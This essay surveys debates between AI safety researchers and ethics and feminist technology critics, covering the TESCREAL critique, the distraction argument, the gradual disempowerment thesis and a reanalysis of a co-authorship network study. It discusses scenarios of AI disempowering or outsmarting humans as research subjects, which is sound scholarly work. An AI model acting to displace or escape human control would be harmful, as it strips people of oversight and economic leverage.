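In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many organisations treat artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal. They attributed this to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they called the "TESCREAL bundle" and traced to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argued, on engineering grounds that do not depend on this history, that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything,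 whereas testers can check a system built for a defined task. They urged researchers to build the second kind.

The writer Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres's label "TESCREAL" lumps together movements and people that disagree with one another. A safety researcher can add that an idea's origins do not make it false. For example, whether governments listen less to people they no longer tax does not depend on what transhumanists believed in the 1990s. But the history is relevant to the term "existential catastrophe", because the practice of measuring catastrophe by humanity's lost potential comes from Bostrom, one of Gebru and Torres's main targets.

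Neither side seems to have noticed how useful Gebru and Torres's engineering recommendation is to writers on gradual disempowerment. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on AI being able to do nearly any task. If companies built only systems for defined tasks, as Gebru and Torres recommend, people would keep the work that falls between those tasks. This would serve both camps for different reasons, though a company could get around it by combining enough narrow systems.

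Lazar and Nelson argued in their *Science* editorial that technical methods alone cannot make AI safe, because safety also depends on the institutions and people around a system, and that technologists should not decide by themselves which harms matter. Nelson rejected the way safety researchers frame the problem, but she later worked with them as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts prepared for governments.

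### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The most common objection, which Klein and D'Ignazio share, is that fear of unlikely disasters uses up money, talent and attention, so justice for marginalised people always has to wait. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "Distraction Argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both.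 It does not settle whether grant-makers and legislators can address both, since money a foundation spends on one problem is not available for the other.

Gradual disempowerment changes the argument between the two camps, because jobs and the concentration of power are present concerns as well as future ones. A regulator who tracked how many decisions a welfare agency had automated would be collecting evidence for both. The camps would still compete for money, however, because a grant to study whether AI will make people economically useless in 2040 does not help a claimant who lost her benefits this year.

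Safety researchers complain in turn that engineers find it hard to translate a demand for justice or inclusion into a change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Scoping Argument". It fairly describes some recommendations, but design justice and Maas's proposals for participation are quite specific. Kulveit and colleagues are also in a weak position to make this complaint, since their own proposal to align whole societies is at least as vague.

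### Whether critics have discussed the gradual version

The statement on the pause letter, the *Science* editorial, the paper by Gebru and Torres, and "Data Feminism for AI" all appeared before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, so none of them could have addressed it. Christiano's post had been available since 2019 and Kasirzadeh's paper since early 2024, but critics mostly addressed the scenario in which a machine outsmarts its makers, which was also the one most safety researchers and journalists were presenting.

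The pause letter did come closer to the gradual account in asking whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and risk losing control of civilisation. In their reply, Gebru, Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors took up its language about adapting to disruption rather than the question of what would happen to people whom nobody needed to employ.

In 2017, the feminist scholar of technology Judy Wajcman reviewed several books on automation for the *British Journal of Sociology*. Most of the books predicted that this wave of automation would differ from earlier ones and destroy jobs on an unprecedented scale. She thought they exaggerated these claims and left out the politics. She argued that futures are always social, and that public bodies should have more say in them than markets or the technology industry. Her review addressed one premise of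 gradual disempowerment eight years before the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared, but not the paper's conclusion about states and culture. She was also writing nearly six years before ChatGPT, so her doubts about what machines could do need to be reassessed.

Critics have continued to publish since January 2025. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of AI doom and sales pitches for AI as two forms of the same hype, since both assume that the technology will soon become enormously powerful. The objection also applies to gradual disempowerment, because that argument fails if AI cannot do most human work. At the same 2025 machine learning conference as Kulveit and colleagues, Mitchell and many co-authors argued that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence as their guiding goal.

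The clearest answer to the gradual disempowerment accounts from a scholar who uses STS is Jedlička's, from August 2026. He discusses both papers in detail and draws on the history of technology and the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a leading STS scholar. His bibliography includes Winner but not Haraway, Wajcman or Benjamin. Oddly, he cites Winner when describing technological determinism, although Winner preferred to speak of sleepwalking.

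No reply to Kulveit and colleagues by a feminist scholar was found, but their paper is less than two years old, so the absence proves little. Kilian's article took about a year and a half to go from preprint to printed journal, and feminist scholars of technology often write books, which take longer. Readers looking for earlier feminist work on superintelligence may find "Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary", but it was a hoax that three opponents of such scholarship submitted to a journal and revealed in 2018.

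### People who have worked on both sides

Some researchers knew both fields before the term "gradual disempowerment" was in use. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) used science and technology studies (STS) to examine AI safety, fairness in machine learning, and the design of robots that work near people. One of its five authors, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety centre at Berkeley.

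They relied on a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues on "abstraction traps", the mistakes that computer scientists make when they separate a technical problem from its social setting. The framing trap is modelling too little of the system, for example by checking whether a benefits score is accurate without asking what officials do with it. The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it does not suit, and the formalism trap is treating a disputed idea such as fairness as though a formula could capture it. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology.

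Andrus and colleagues argued that each field had organised around one danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fairness research and accidents for robotics. Researchers could avoid the traps within their field's problem without ever asking why the field had chosen it. They found AI safety the weakest on history and on examining its own assumptions. Fairness researchers engaged more with STS and were increasingly willing to say that some systems, such as police facial recognition, should not exist.

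The 2021 paper advised safety researchers to move on from thought experiments about paperclip-making robots and compare the different ways AI and society interact. Kulveit and colleagues did much of this four years later when they compared the economy, culture and the state. They still judged importance by extinction and permanent loss, so a reader persuaded by the 2021 paper would say that they had widened the problem without questioning where it came from. Kasirzadeh went further in the direction the 2021 paper recommended, arguing that social and existential risks should be studied together.

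The 2025 sociotechnical agenda shows how few people make these connections. Besides Krueger and Turan, its authors include Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on abstraction traps, and Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper that put structural risks out of scope.

### Counting collaborations

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords and had a language model remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

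Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same camp. If the camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation is real. They describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but that cannot be right, because a shared paper counts towards both co-authors' records. Someone with only safety papers could not have written with someone who has only ethics papers, so the 17% of collaborations that cross the divide would be impossible. The calculation must have assigned at least some people with mixed records to the camp they leaned towards. Such people made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, so the two camps look less separate than they do from the 83.1% figure alone.

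Their other main finding is that a small group connects the safety and ethics camps. To test this, they kept the network unchanged, reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random and repeated the measurement.

| | Actual network | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
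| Safety and ethics authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results concern 5% of authors. In either form, the figure is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular, since academic networks generally depend on a few prolific people and the share is almost as high when the labels are meaningless. The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap, because fewer people can reach the other camp through shared co-authors than chance would predict.

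Co-authorship also doesn't capture engagement through reading and criticism. Gebru has spent years arguing against the other camp in print, which creates no link in this network, while writing one technical paper together links two people. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and describe their results as a measure of social separation rather than intellectual influence. They are less careful about common ground, citing broad support for the 2023 moratorium as something the camps share, although Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" had publicly criticised the letter that proposed it.

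At these conferences, "AI ethics" mostly means research on bias, transparency and accountability in machine learning, not feminist STS. Some feminist work appears there, including "Data Feminism for AI", but Winner and Haraway wrote books and essays that no conference database would contain. The data also leave out the 2025 machine learning conference where Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper. The study therefore cannot show how far structural critics and theorists of gradual disempowerment have read one another.

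Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks and shared benchmarks to bring the camps together, such as a test of whether a model both resists misuse and treats groups fairly. Such a test would produce more joint papers, but researchers could write all of them without asking what happens to people whom institutions no longer need.
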